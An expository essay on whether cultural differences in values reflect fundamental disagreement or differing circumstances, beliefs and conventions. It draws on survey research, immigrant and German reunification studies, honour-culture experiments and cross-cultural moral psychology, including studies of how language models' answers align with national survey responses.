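One explanation is that gender equality was less prominent in Turkish politics, so people took "equality" to mean other kinds, such as equality between rich and poor. That would be a difference in convention or experience. Another explanation is that some respondents thought men and women should have different roles and saw no conflict between this and equality. If they would still think so after learning every relevant fact, the disagreement is fundamental, but it is hard to see because both sides use the same word, as a warrior and a pacifist can when they both value "courage".

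People agree even more readily about benevolence. Almost nobody rejects helping the people around them, so the ratings cluster near the top of the scale and countries can differ only a little. Disagreements start when helping requires giving something up, for example when a man with a job to fill has to choose between his cousin and a more capable stranger. Hiring the cousin expresses benevolence and hiring the stranger expresses universalism, both of which Schwartz's theory places near the top everywhere. A ranking of the ten values shows which of the two comes first on average, but not how much of one a person would give up for the other.

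### Agreement with ten models across Europe

Wightman and colleagues make a similar comparison with language models. They used the latest wave of the European Social Survey, from 2023 and 2024, which covers 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek each question 20 times in English, and kept each model's most common answer. They then scored how close each respondent's answers were to each model's, from 0 to 1.

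The broad set of questions includes the 21 portraits and questions about trust, climate change, income differences, gay rights and relations between men and women. Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least, and their averages were 0.09 apart. The widest gap for any single social characteristic, such as education or income, was 0.05, for religious denomination.

A respondent's country alone explained from 7.3% (Mistral Large) to 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variance in these scores. For the other eight models, it explained between 15% and 22%. That was at least as much as 15 social characteristics combined, including age, education, occupation and religion. Country and social characteristics together explained more than either alone, up to 42.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

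Country mattered much less on the portraits alone for six models: the two GPT models, the two DeepSeek models and the two versions of Mistral Medium. Their results match the prediction that countries differ less on abstract values. The contrast would probably be sharper if the portraits were compared with only the remaining questions, since the broad set includes the portraits. But for Claude Opus 4.6, country remained far more informative than the social characteristics even on the portraits.

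These percentages measure variance in agreement with a model, not variance in values. Suppose everyone in one country answers 1 on a five-point scale, everyone in another answers 5, and a model answers 3. Everyone is two points from the model and gets the same score, so country explains none of the variance in agreement, although it explains all of the variance in the answers. If the model answered 5 instead, country would explain all of the variance in agreement too.

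The share that country explained was almost four times as high for one model as for another. The human answers were the same in all ten comparisons, so this difference must come from the models' answers. Mistral Large, which had the lowest share, often chose the middle of the scale, where differences of the kind in the example cancel out. The lower figures for the portraits could therefore reflect where six models' answers happened to fall on the scale, as well as how much Europeans agree.

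Wightman and colleagues also checked whether countries differ because they have different mixes of people. If Sweden has more graduates than Bulgaria, and graduates everywhere agree more with the models, Sweden will score higher even if the countries are otherwise the same. The researchers gave more weight to kinds of respondents who were less common in their own country than in the whole survey, so that every country had roughly the same mix. The spread of the country averages shrank by only 1% to 15%, depending on the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

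The remaining gaps could still come from circumstances, because the reweighting equalises those that vary from person to person but not those that a whole country shares, such as its laws, its prices and the honesty of its officials. It also equalises only relative income. The survey records which tenth of their own country's incomes respondents fall into, and a household in the top tenth in Bulgaria usually has less money than one in the top tenth in Sweden. Some differences in religious denomination also remained after the weighting. But the results make it unlikely that the gaps between European countries come mostly from how many graduates, pensioners or farmers each one has.

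### When a small share means a large gap

Two countries can differ widely on a practical question even when only a small share of the variation in the underlying value lies between them. In the two invented countries with average scores of 4.0 and 4.6, that share was 8%. Suppose the score measures how much people care about obedience, and everyone above 4.3 thinks schools should punish pupils who talk back. Then 38% of people in the first country and 62% in the second would support punishment. The modest difference in values would be enough to produce opposite majorities, without any difference in conditions or beliefs.

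Researchers who calculated the share from those yes-or-no answers would get about 6%, less than the 8% for the underlying value. By the same method, the gap of about 42 points between Russian and American respondents on democracy and the economy comes to a share of about 19%. The shares of 2% to 12% for abstract values are therefore not so far below the share for a striking benchmark gap, and they can't be compared directly with differences in percentage points because the units differ.

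Real data also suggest that small differences in averages matter. *What Kinds of Value Motives* cites research in which the average values of a country's people predicted individuals' moral attitudes. The values may not cause the attitudes, since poverty or religion could affect both.

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, argue that the share of variance among individuals is the wrong measure. In their view, culture belongs to groups, and a person's answers contain a lot of random noise that averages out over many people. According to the World Values Survey's summary of the paper, differences between nations account for most of the variation in average values across towns and regions, and ethnic, linguistic, religious and social groups add very little.

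Averaging changes the result so much because it shrinks the variance within countries but not the variance between them. Suppose researchers sample 100 people from each of many towns in the invented countries, and the towns within a country differ only by chance. The variance of the town averages within a country is then 1/100 = 0.01, while the variance between countries is still 0.09. The share between countries rises from 8% to 0.09/0.10 = 90%, even though individual answers are the same.

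Both figures are correct, because a town's average is a good guide to its country (the 90%) even though an individual's answer is a poor one (the 8%). Akaliyski and colleagues are right that some of the variation within countries is noise. If half of it were, removing the noise would raise the share of individual variation that lies between countries from 8% to about 15%. But averaging also removes real disagreement between neighbours. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* objects to country averages for a related reason. If half of a country's people put excitement first and the other half put security first, the average describes someone who cares moderately about both, and nobody in the country may be like that.

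Towns could cluster by nation because nations have different fundamental values or because their people live in different circumstances. People across Bulgaria share a history and a school system, which could have shaped what they care about. They also share a government, a labour market and newspapers, which could affect their answers even if they cared about the same things as Swedes. To separate the two explanations, researchers need people whose conditions have changed since they grew up, such as migrants or people who have lived through a boom or a collapse.

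## Do people's answers change when their conditions change?

People's answers change with their conditions, but slowly and often only partly. Western Europeans became much more tolerant between the 1980s and 2006, partly because generations that had grown up in safety replaced generations that hadn't. But immigrants still resemble the people of their birth country after 20 years abroad, and East Germans still differed from West Germans 27 years after reunification. Present conditions therefore can't fully explain national gaps, although the lasting differences may be in beliefs rather than values.

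### Security in youth and priorities in later life

In 1971 Ronald Inglehart suggested that people who grow up in security care less about survival and more about self-expression for the rest of their lives. He explains in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008) that the theory combines two hypotheses.

The scarcity hypothesis is that nearly everyone wants freedom, but people give priority to their most urgent needs. On its own, this would mean that national gaps reflect circumstances, because people with the same wants would have different priorities under different conditions. The socialisation hypothesis is that people's basic priorities reflect the conditions of their youth and change little in adulthood. If so, people keep their priorities after those conditions have gone, which is more like having different values.

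Inglehart thinks that how secure people feel shapes their priorities, and that this feeling depends on the welfare state and other people's sense of security as well as on income. This helps explain why priorities can differ between equally rich countries. It also makes the theory harder to refute, unless researchers measure the feeling of security separately from the priorities it is supposed to explain.

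The theory predicts that a country's average values can change even if no individual's values do. Post-materialists put free speech and a say in government before order and stable prices. Suppose a country has four generations of equal size, and the share of post-materialists is 10% in the oldest, 20% and 30% in the next two, and 40% in the youngest. The average is 25%. Twenty years later, the oldest generation has died and half of the new one are post-materialists. If nobody else has changed their mind, the average is now 35%. If young people were post-materialist only because they were young, each generation would become more materialist as it aged, and the average would stay at 25%.

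| If priorities depend on | Someone followed through life | During a recession |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Becomes more materialist | Doesn't change |
| Conditions in youth | Stays about the same | Doesn't change |
| Present conditions | Moves with the economy | Becomes more materialist until it ends |

Inglehart expected a mixture of the last two rows. He thought a recession would push every generation towards materialism, and that each would return to its earlier level when the economy recovered.

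### Thirty-five years of surveys in Western Europe

Inglehart tested this with surveys from Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. In 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or over, while post-materialists slightly outnumbered materialists among those under 25. He then followed each generation until 2006, using new samples of people born in the same years. Every generation became more materialist when inflation was high, but the shift reversed afterwards. None became more materialist in the long run, and most ended slightly less so. Across all six countries, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by 4 to 1 in the early 1970s, but by 2006 there were slightly more post-materialists.

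The change then slowed. People born after 1965 were no more post-materialist than those born just before them. Inglehart attributes this to rising inequality, youth unemployment and cuts to the welfare state. His explanation fits the theory, but he offered it after seeing the result.

Moral judgments changed as well. In five of the six countries (all but Belgium), the share of people who said that homosexuality is never justifiable fell from 44% in 1981 to 21% in 2006. Generational replacement can't explain the whole drop, as Inglehart agrees. Even among the youngest adults in 1981, those aged 18 to 24, 34% gave that answer, and people of that generation or older still made up about half of all adults in 2006. If none of them had changed their minds, they alone would have contributed at least 17 of the 21 points, and very few younger adults could have given the same answer, so many adults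 must have become more tolerant.

Answers can also change too fast for one generation to have replaced another. Daryani and colleagues mention that several former Soviet countries moved towards survival and traditional values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s.

Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, found that economic security during people's formative years had no significant effect on their later answers. The answers depended instead on the state of the economy at the time of the interview and on education, and younger generations scored higher because they had more education. It is unclear why education has this effect. It may change what people care about or what they believe, or educated people may be more likely to have grown up in comfortable homes.

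Another objection is that the index's only directly economic aim is fighting rising prices. A man who has lost his job while prices are steady has no reason to choose that aim, so he may choose free speech instead and look like a post-materialist. *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change* describes experiments in Canada and Germany that replaced the aim about prices with one about unemployment. This greatly changed how many respondents counted as materialists. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent shift since the early 1980s comes from the wording. Their argument doesn't apply to the question about homosexuality, which doesn't mention the economy.

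### National wealth, climate and disease

Richer countries are more post-materialist, as the theory predicts. Inglehart reports a correlation of .64 between national income per head and the average score on the index, so income accounts for about 41% of the variation between countries. In his data, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by 55 to 1 in Pakistan and 28 to 1 in Russia, while post-materialists led by 2 to 1 in the United States and 5 to 1 in Sweden. He also found that old and young people gave similar answers in poor countries that had seen little growth for fifty years, which is good evidence against the idea that people everywhere become more traditional as they age.

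But income leaves a lot unexplained. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), Inglehart and Wayne Baker compared 65 societies and found that a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or Communist past was still associated with different answers after economic development. People of different religions in the same country differed much less than people in different countries. Inglehart and Baker think this is because schools and mass media pass on a national culture to everyone. But people in the same country also share its present conditions, which could make their answers similar too.

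Shalom Schwartz, whose ten basic values underlie the survey portraits of imaginary people, thinks most researchers look for the causes of culture in much too recent a period. *Causes of Culture* (Schwartz, 2009) cites correlations of .91 and .94 between 38 countries' scores on the two axes of the cultural map and their scores about nine years later. The countries therefore kept nearly the same order, but all their scores could have changed.

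Schwartz also warns that culture may affect wealth. A country that encourages independent thinking may innovate more and so grow richer. Across 64 countries, 1995 scores for how much a culture favours autonomy over loyalty to the group accounted for 19% of the change in income per head between 1950 and 2004. But most of that growth came before 1995, so the growth may have produced the autonomy.

To avoid this problem, Schwartz looked for older causes that today's culture could not have influenced. Across 74 countries, people put more weight on tradition and group loyalty where the population was ethnically diverse, where state institutions had a short history, and where the historically dominant religion was Islam rather than Protestantism or Catholicism. These are correlations too, and a country's distant past may affect people's answers through its present institutions.

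Fischer (2021) tested several theories that climate and infectious disease shape values, such as the idea that people exposed to many diseases might become wary of strangers and new customs. It used data on individuals, first 64,491 people in 49 countries and then 81,991 people in 58. The prevalence of parasites did not significantly predict their values, contrary to earlier studies that compared only national averages. Climate seemed to matter mainly in combination with education.

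Wealth had a more complicated effect. Fischer found that openness to new things was greater both in richer countries and among richer people. Concern for others was also greater in richer countries, but richer people within a country cared more about their own success and status. Someone who compared only countries might wrongly conclude that people become less selfish as their income rises.

### Immigrants and their children

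Comparing immigrants within one country is a better test than comparing countries, because the immigrants live under the same laws and in the same economy. If only present surroundings mattered, immigrants with similar incomes, ages and education would give similar answers wherever they came from.

Luttmer and Singhal (2011) made this comparison in *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution*. They used the European Social Survey to study immigrants in 32 countries, who said on a five-point scale how much they favoured income redistribution. In simplified form, their equation was

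immigrant's answer = 0.34 × average answer in the birth country + personal characteristics + effect of the country of residence.

The last term covers everything that immigrants in the same country share, including its prices, laws and culture. Suppose two immigrants in Switzerland are alike in age, income and education, but natives of their birth countries average 4.2 and 3.2. We would expect the immigrants' answers to differ by 0.34 points, or about a third of that gap. This effect was about as large as that of household income.

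The other two thirds of the gap don't necessarily show how far immigrants adapted, because people who leave a country may already have disagreed with their compatriots, for example because they disliked high taxes. Selective migration could also exaggerate the effect of origin if the poorest people left one country and the richest left another. Luttmer and Singhal accounted for how much each person stood to gain or lose from redistribution and still found the effect. They also argue that people who move to many different countries are unlikely to all be unusual in the same way, which makes selective migration a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

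Immigrants might also be slow to learn about their new country. In an earlier version of the paper, Luttmer and Singhal (2008) found that the effect of origin was smaller among immigrants who had stayed longer, but still strong after more than 20 years. Among people born in the country to an immigrant parent, it was about two thirds as large as among immigrants. Immigrants from countries that favour redistribution were also more likely to vote for parties that support it, so the result doesn't just reflect how they answer surveys. Nearly all the birth countries were European, so these figures may not apply to someone who moves from Nigeria to Canada.

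In *Culture*, Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli (2009) studied what people did instead of what they said. They asked whether American-born women with immigrant parents lived more like women in their parents' countries. The sample in the 2005 working paper was 6,774 married women aged 30 to 40 in the 1970 American census, whose fathers came from 25 countries. For each country, the researchers looked up how many women were in the workforce and how many children women had in about 1950. The women in the sample grew up in the United States, so economic conditions in their fathers' countries should not have affected them directly.

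On average, the women worked 15.2 weeks a year and had 3.1 children. A woman worked about one week more per year if women's workforce participation in her father's country was one standard deviation (11.4 percentage points) higher. She had about 0.4 more children if women in that country had one standard deviation (1.8) more children. These estimates account for education, the husband's income and the area where the couple lived.

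Women's participation in the workforce in the father's country did not predict how much American-born men worked. We would expect it to if it reflected a general economic advantage, such as better education or more useful contacts among immigrant families from some countries. Fertility in the father's country did predict how many children the men had. The effects on women were also stronger for groups that tended to live in the same neighbourhoods, which suggests that neighbours as well as parents passed on a way of life.

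The result for work is less secure than the result for children. Gay (2023) replicated both results from *Culture* with almost the same data, then tested them in two other samples from the 1970 census. The link with the number of children held in both samples, but the link with hours worked was not significant in either. When all three samples were combined, the link with hours worked was significant but only about 60% as large as in the original sample. Selective migration could also affect these findings, because the women's parents were not a random sample of people in their home countries.

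### Two systems in one country

Germany's division makes it possible to compare people who mostly did not choose their system. From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a Communist government that redistributed a great deal and intervened heavily in the economy, while West Germans lived in a market economy. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) found that East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did after reunification, even when accounting for who stood to benefit. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under Communism for longer.

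This difference by age fits only part of Inglehart's theory. If people's priorities were fixed by adulthood, twenty more years of Communism in middle age should have had little effect. Adult experience therefore probably mattered too, although the generations also differed in other ways.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans were becoming more like West Germans and estimated that the difference would disappear within one to two generations. That estimate may be too short, since *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* found that 27 years after reunification, East Germans still favoured redistribution more than West Germans did, and the two groups were converging more slowly than before. People born after reunification also showed signs of having inherited their parents' preferences.

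The comparison assumes that East and West Germans would have given similar answers if the country had never been divided. It also can't show which part of life in the East affected people's answers. In NBER's summary, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln suggest that schools may have taught people the virtues of Communism, or that people may have got used to a large public sector. Schooling may have led people to value equality for its own sake, while experience of a large public sector may have left them believing that governments provide reliable pensions and jobs. Conditions in the two parts of Germany also still differed, and accounting for people's own economic interests doesn't remove all of those differences.

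### Inherited beliefs and inherited values

If a difference persists after people move, their present conditions can't fully explain it, but it isn't necessarily a difference in fundamental values. Fernández and Fogli say that they can't separate inherited preferences from inherited beliefs, such as the belief that children do better if their mother stays at home. A woman can't easily check this belief, because she never sees how her child would have turned out if she had chosen differently. She might want the same things for her children as her neighbours do and still work less because of something her parents told her.

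Some beliefs are easier to correct than others. An immigrant who expects officials to steal taxes should learn after 20 years in Switzerland that they mostly don't. But she could live there all her life without finding out whether most poor people are poor because of bad luck. If she thinks they are, she may favour more redistribution than her neighbours do, even if she cares no more about equality. Researchers could test this by comparing immigrants from different countries who hold the same beliefs about poverty and the government. Any effect of origin that disappeared in this comparison would probably have come from those beliefs.

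The European surveys suggest a similar distinction. Inflation pushed every generation towards materialism for a few years, which was a response to circumstances. The level each generation then returned to is more likely to reflect its values, though it could also reflect lasting beliefs about how safe the world is.

If that level does reflect values, they are still values even though conditions in youth produced them. Someone who lived through a famine as a child, for example, may still hate waste as an adult. An AI system advising people with such values would have to consider those values as well as their present incomes.

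### How well models follow a changing country

A model's description of a country can be accurate for one period and wrong for the next, because people's answers change over the years. Daryani and colleagues asked four models to estimate the answers of people in 40 countries, and also tested whether the models could identify how those answers had changed. They calculated each country's position on the cultural map in three or four waves of the World Values Survey between about 1999 and 2023. Only four countries, including Russia, hardly moved. Ten moved steadily in one direction, six reversed direction, and the other twenty showed no clear pattern.

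The researchers named a country without a year to check which survey wave the model's answers most resembled. They also named specific years and compared the change in each model's answers for a country with the actual change in that country's survey answers.

| Model | Average lag behind the latest survey | Share of real movement in the ten steadily moving countries (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 45% |
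| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 68% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 56% |

The lags may be somewhat exaggerated. A model's answers could resemble the latest wave or an earlier one, but there was no later wave, so even random errors would make a model look out of date on average. The finding that models underestimate change doesn't have this problem. All four models also overestimated how much the four stable countries had changed.

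Most countries became more secular and more focused on self-expression during these years, so a model could match the surveys fairly well by moving every country in that direction. To test whether the models also got the timing of each country's changes right, Daryani and colleagues shuffled each model's movements between periods. If the timing was right, the original order should match the surveys better than the shuffled ones. It did for Gemini and Claude, but the difference was not significant for GPT and Qwen. When the researchers left out nine countries with incomplete data, only Gemini's result remained significant.

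The models did worst when a country changed direction. India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe had all reversed sharply. The models reproduced both the reversal and at least half of the movement in only four of the 24 combinations of model and country. For Zimbabwe's reversal in 2012, Claude's estimates turned at the right time but moved only 19% as far as the survey results.

These errors matter most when conditions have suddenly worsened. A model that assumes steady movement towards self-expression may overestimate how much people care about free speech just after a currency collapse, when more of them are worrying about food prices. Daryani and colleagues told the models the year but not what had happened in the country by then, so their results don't show whether a model would do better if told about events such as a currency collapse. The researchers note that models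 may contain historical information that naming a year doesn't bring out.

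## Do people from different cultures agree once they share the same facts?

Immigrants' children may inherit either beliefs or values from their parents, and it is hard to tell which from studies of migration. A more direct test is to give people from two cultures the same facts about the same act and see whether they still judge it differently. If they do, their disagreement may be fundamental.

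Nobody seems to have fully tested whether people from different cultures agree once they share the same facts. Psychologists have changed the facts for people within one culture, and many of them changed their judgments. Other researchers have found groups that seem to agree about the facts but judge an act differently. However, these researchers usually checked only a few of the facts that could matter. Some differences between cultures would probably remain if people shared all the facts, but nobody knows how large they would be.

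### The same act with a different meaning

In *Ethical Relativity?* (1939), the psychologist Karl Duncker argued that people who seem to disagree about an act often have different acts in mind. One of his examples was lending money at interest. When most borrowers needed money to live on, a lender who charged interest was profiting from their hardship. Once borrowers used loans to start businesses, the lender was taking a share of their gains. Moralists could condemn interest in the first case and accept it in the second without changing their principles.

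The social psychologist Solomon Asch developed the argument in a 1952 textbook, using the example of killing elderly parents. Where people believe that the dead keep the bodies they died in, a son might kill his parents before they become frail so that they will be well in the next life. He may feel the same duty as a son who pays for his parents' nursing care.

These examples show how a moral difference could come from circumstances, but not that it did. The belief about the next life may have led to the killings, or people may have adopted it because it made the killings easier to bear.

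The philosopher Richard Boyd made the much stronger claim in 1988 that agreement on non-moral issues would end almost all disagreement about ordinary moral ones. Boyd was a moral realist, meaning he thought moral questions have objective answers. Realists have to explain why people haven't converged on those answers, and factual mistakes are a convenient explanation. Much of the evidence on shared facts comes from the dispute over moral realism.

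### Brandt and the Hopi

Richard Brandt saw that most anthropologists' reports couldn't answer this question, because they didn't record what people believed about the acts they approved of. So he did his own fieldwork among the Hopi, a Native American people in the south-west of the United States, and published the results in 1954. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. One man told Brandt that nobody objected to this.

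Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why the Hopi and white Americans disagreed about animal suffering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, the Hopi he interviewed didn't think that animals were unable to feel pain, or that an afterlife would reward animals for suffering. He found no other belief that could plausibly explain the disagreement, and concluded that the two groups had a basic difference in attitude.

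The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams used Duncker's idea to argue against this conclusion. In her view, the meaning of every practice depends on the culture around it, so we can't be certain that a Hopi and an outsider who discuss the birds are talking about the same thing. The philosopher John Doris and his co-authors reply in the encyclopedia entry that careful interviews can justify some confidence. They add that if the problem were insurmountable, nobody could use such evidence to show that cultures agree, either.

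That reply seems right, but Brandt's case is still fairly weak. He could rule out only the beliefs he thought to ask about. The Hopi might have believed that birds feel pain, but much less than people do. And people can tolerate children's cruelty without approving of it. Plenty of Americans who would stop a child from hurting a bird let their children catch fish for fun, so the two groups may differ less in how much they care about animal pain than in which animals they are used to protecting.

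### Experiments that change the facts

Developmental psychologists have tested more directly whether people's judgments depend on their factual beliefs, which Cecilia Wainryb calls informational assumptions. In a 1991 study, Wainryb asked young people to judge acts such as a father spanking a child who had misbehaved. Those who thought spanking helps children learn were more likely to accept it. She then asked participants to suppose the opposite belief was true, and their judgments tended to change accordingly.

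In later work, Wainryb asked young people to judge practices in other cultures. They were more willing to accept a practice based on a different factual belief than one based on a different moral belief. For example, they might excuse parents who wrongly think a beating drives out illness, but not parents who think it is fine to hurt children for no reason.

These experiments are good evidence that factual beliefs affect some moral judgments, and they avoid a weakness of ordinary surveys, in which people who hold a belief may differ from others in many ways. But Wainryb mainly compared what the same people said under different assumptions, not what people said in different countries. Suppose that believing spanking is beneficial raises approval of it from 20% to 70% in one country and from 40% to 90% in another. An experiment in either country would find an effect of 50 points. Yet approval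 would be 20 points higher in the second country even if everyone in both countries held the same belief. Researchers would have to run the experiment in both countries to find that difference.

Supposing something is also different from learning it. A mother who says she would stop spanking if it didn't work may think of other reasons to spank when a doctor shows her evidence that it doesn't.

### Honour in the American South

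The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen compared two groups who share a language, a government and most of their beliefs. In a culture of honour, a man who lets an insult pass looks weak, so he has to punish the other man or make him take it back. Nisbett and Cohen argued in 1996 that such cultures develop where property is easy to steal and the state can't stop thieves. Nobody can carry off a farmer's field, but a herder can lose all his animals in one night, so he benefits from seeming dangerous.

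Many white settlers in the American South came from herding areas of Britain. Herding has since almost disappeared from the South, and southerners can call the police. But Nisbett and Cohen found that white southerners were still more likely than northerners to consider violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts, and to think that a man who didn't respond violently was "not much of a man".

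Nisbett and Cohen sent hundreds of employers around the country a letter from an invented job applicant, a hardworking 27-year-old from Michigan with one conviction. In one version, the applicant had killed a man in a fight after the man told everyone in a bar that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, laughed at the applicant and challenged him to step outside. In the other, the applicant had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers were. The two groups treated the thief alike, so southerners weren't just more polite or more forgiving of crime in general.

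In the other experiment, white male students at the University of Michigan gave a saliva sample and then walked down a narrow corridor, where an actor bumped into them and called them an "asshole". The researchers took another sample a few minutes later and measured cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, and testosterone, which is associated with aggression. The approximate increases were:

| | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
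|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortisol | 85% | 40% | 35% | 40% |
| Testosterone | 14% | 4% | 5% | 4% |

Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that shared facts would not remove this disagreement. Northerners and southerners already agree that the man in the bar provoked the applicant, and that "asshole" is an insult. Self-interest doesn't explain the difference either, since the southern employers excused a stranger from Michigan. There is also no sign that southerners reason worse than northerners. If southerners learned that their code of honour leads to killings, some might give it up, but others might think honour is worth those deaths.

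This argument is strong on the facts of the insult itself but weaker on what happens afterwards. A southern employer may expect a man who walks away to lose his friends' respect and attract more bullies, while a northern employer may expect people to forget it by the next morning. If so, part of the difference is in beliefs or conventions. The corridor experiment partly answers this objection, because the students were far from home and had little reputation to protect in front of a stranger. But hormone levels don't show what someone thinks is right, since a man can be furious and still believe he shouldn't hit anyone.

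The philosopher Ben Fraser and the psychologist Marc Hauser made a different objection in 2010. They accept that northerners disapprove of the violence more strongly, but don't think this is a real moral disagreement. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, adds that southerners may simply be more willing to forgive. The most sympathetic southern employer did sound forgiving, calling the killing "just an unfortunate incident". But forgiveness is a weaker explanation for the survey answers, because those respondents said violence was justified. And if southerners give honour more weight against the harm of violence, that is a difference in values even if both groups think the applicant did wrong.

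Dan Demetriou, in *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014), argues that honour is a set of rules for competing for prestige, not a way of deterring thieves. On this view, honour differs more from liberal morality than Nisbett and Cohen supposed. But Demetriou also finds its principles plausible in some settings, which he takes to support moral pluralism, the view that there is more than one sound set of moral principles. On his account, a northerner could come to see the value of honour without concluding that it should govern a bar fight.

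### An innocent man and a riot

Doris and Plakias's other main example is an unpublished study by Peng and colleagues, which Fitzpatrick describes. Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. If the authorities don't punish someone at once, the townspeople will riot and kill many people. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say that this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say that it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment.

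The researchers also asked factual questions, including whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused pain and suffering. The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly. Doris and Plakias conclude that different views of the facts don't readily explain the disagreement.

This design is better than most because it checks some of the beliefs instead of assuming them. But people can answer both questions the same way and still expect very different outcomes. Suppose two students agree that a riot would kill 20 people, and that framing an innocent man is as bad as 10 deaths. The first is 90% sure that the riot would happen, so she expects 0.9 × 20 = 18 deaths and supports framing him. The second thinks the police would probably stop it and puts the chance of a riot at 30%, so he expects 6 deaths and opposes it. The riot was certain in the story, but readers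 don't always believe what they read. The students might also have disagreed about whether the truth would come out, and how that would affect trust in the courts.

Fitzpatrick thinks the two groups agree on more than their verdicts suggest. The Chinese students blamed the townspeople, so they seemed to recognise that someone had wronged the innocent man. Both groups may therefore care about individual liberty and social harmony, but disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. That disagreement may worry a moral realist less than a complete clash of principles, but it would still be a difference in values if it remained after the groups agreed on the facts of the riot.

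Doris and Plakias thought that the students could judge impartially because the case was hypothetical. *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues instead that answers to such scenarios reveal partiality and other defects that an ideal judge wouldn't have. A student might sympathise more with the townspeople who would die than with the accused man, or the reverse. The study doesn't show whether this happened. Peng and colleagues never published it, so the size of the difference between the groups is also hard to judge.

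### Dividing money in fifteen societies

Economic games give people in different cultures more nearly the same facts because researchers create the situation. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play three of these games. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of some money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. The dictator game is the same except that the second player can't refuse. In the public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers increase and divide equally among the players.

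Offers and contributions varied a great deal between the societies, although the average player wasn't purely self-interested in any of them. In *Moral realism and cross-cultural normative diversity*, Machery, Kelly and Stich consider this a clear case of fundamental disagreement. The researchers had explained the rules, given everyone practice and checked that they understood. Differences in strategy or in willingness to take risks couldn't fully account for the results. Machery and colleagues therefore think that the players had different ideas of how to divide a windfall fairly, and can't see what factual disagreement would explain the difference.

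Players who understood the rules may still have disagreed about what kind of situation they were in. Henrich and colleagues report that the Orma, a people in Kenya, compared the public goods game to *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for village projects such as schools. An Orma player who contributed generously may have been following the rules for *harambee*, while someone without such a custom may have seen only a strange game with a foreigner's money. That would be a difference in convention. Of these cases, the games are the best at ruling out disagreement about who gets what, but they don't control for what the act means to the players.

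### Accidents and intentions

A fourth set of studies concerns whether people judge harm differently when it is done on purpose. The anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) tested this in eight traditional small-scale societies and two Western ones, one urban and one rural. Participants heard short stories about theft, poisoning, bodily harm and breaking a food taboo, in which the person acted either intentionally or by accident. They then said how bad the act was, what others would think of the person, whether he did it on purpose, and whether he deserved reward or punishment.

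In both Western societies and some of the others, people judged intentional acts much more harshly than accidents. In the rest, intentions made little or no difference. The Yasawans, who live on islands in Fiji, rated all the acts about the same, whether or not they were intentional.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that the Yasawans' answers reflect their moral judgments. In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, he points out that they mostly chose the middle of a five-point scale, and suggests that they may have thought this was the proper way to answer. The stories were also unlike their lives, because the theft took place between strangers and nearly all Yasawans know each other. Other research has found that they consider it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from people in their own village.

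Barrett and colleagues mention another possible explanation. In some contexts, people in that part of the Pacific consider it wrong to speculate about other people's reasons. A Yasawan might privately think that an accident is less bad than a deliberate poisoning but feel it would be improper to say so, which would be a difference in convention about speech. Or he might think that nobody can know what another person intended, which is a factual belief. In his reply to Sperber, Barrett agrees that different interpretations of the stories could account for some or even all of the variation. He adds that it could also come from real differences of opinion about the same acts, and that finding out will take a lot more work.

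Agreement also depends on the kind of judgment people are making. According to Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, people judge how wrong an act was mainly by what the person wanted and believed, but they give the outcome much more weight when they assign blame or punishment. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that in some contexts, people everywhere judge only by actions and outcomes. So two societies could care equally about intentions but differ on whether a story calls for judging wrongness, blame or punishment.

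Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found something similar in Madagascar. Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related. They believe that innocent people will suffer for it and that the whole community has to repair the damage. Astuti and Bloch found that people understood the role of intentions well when reasoning about incest and other wrongs, although an outsider might infer from these beliefs that intentions don't matter there. People separated the question of whom to blame from the question of what incest would do to society, which disturbed them more.

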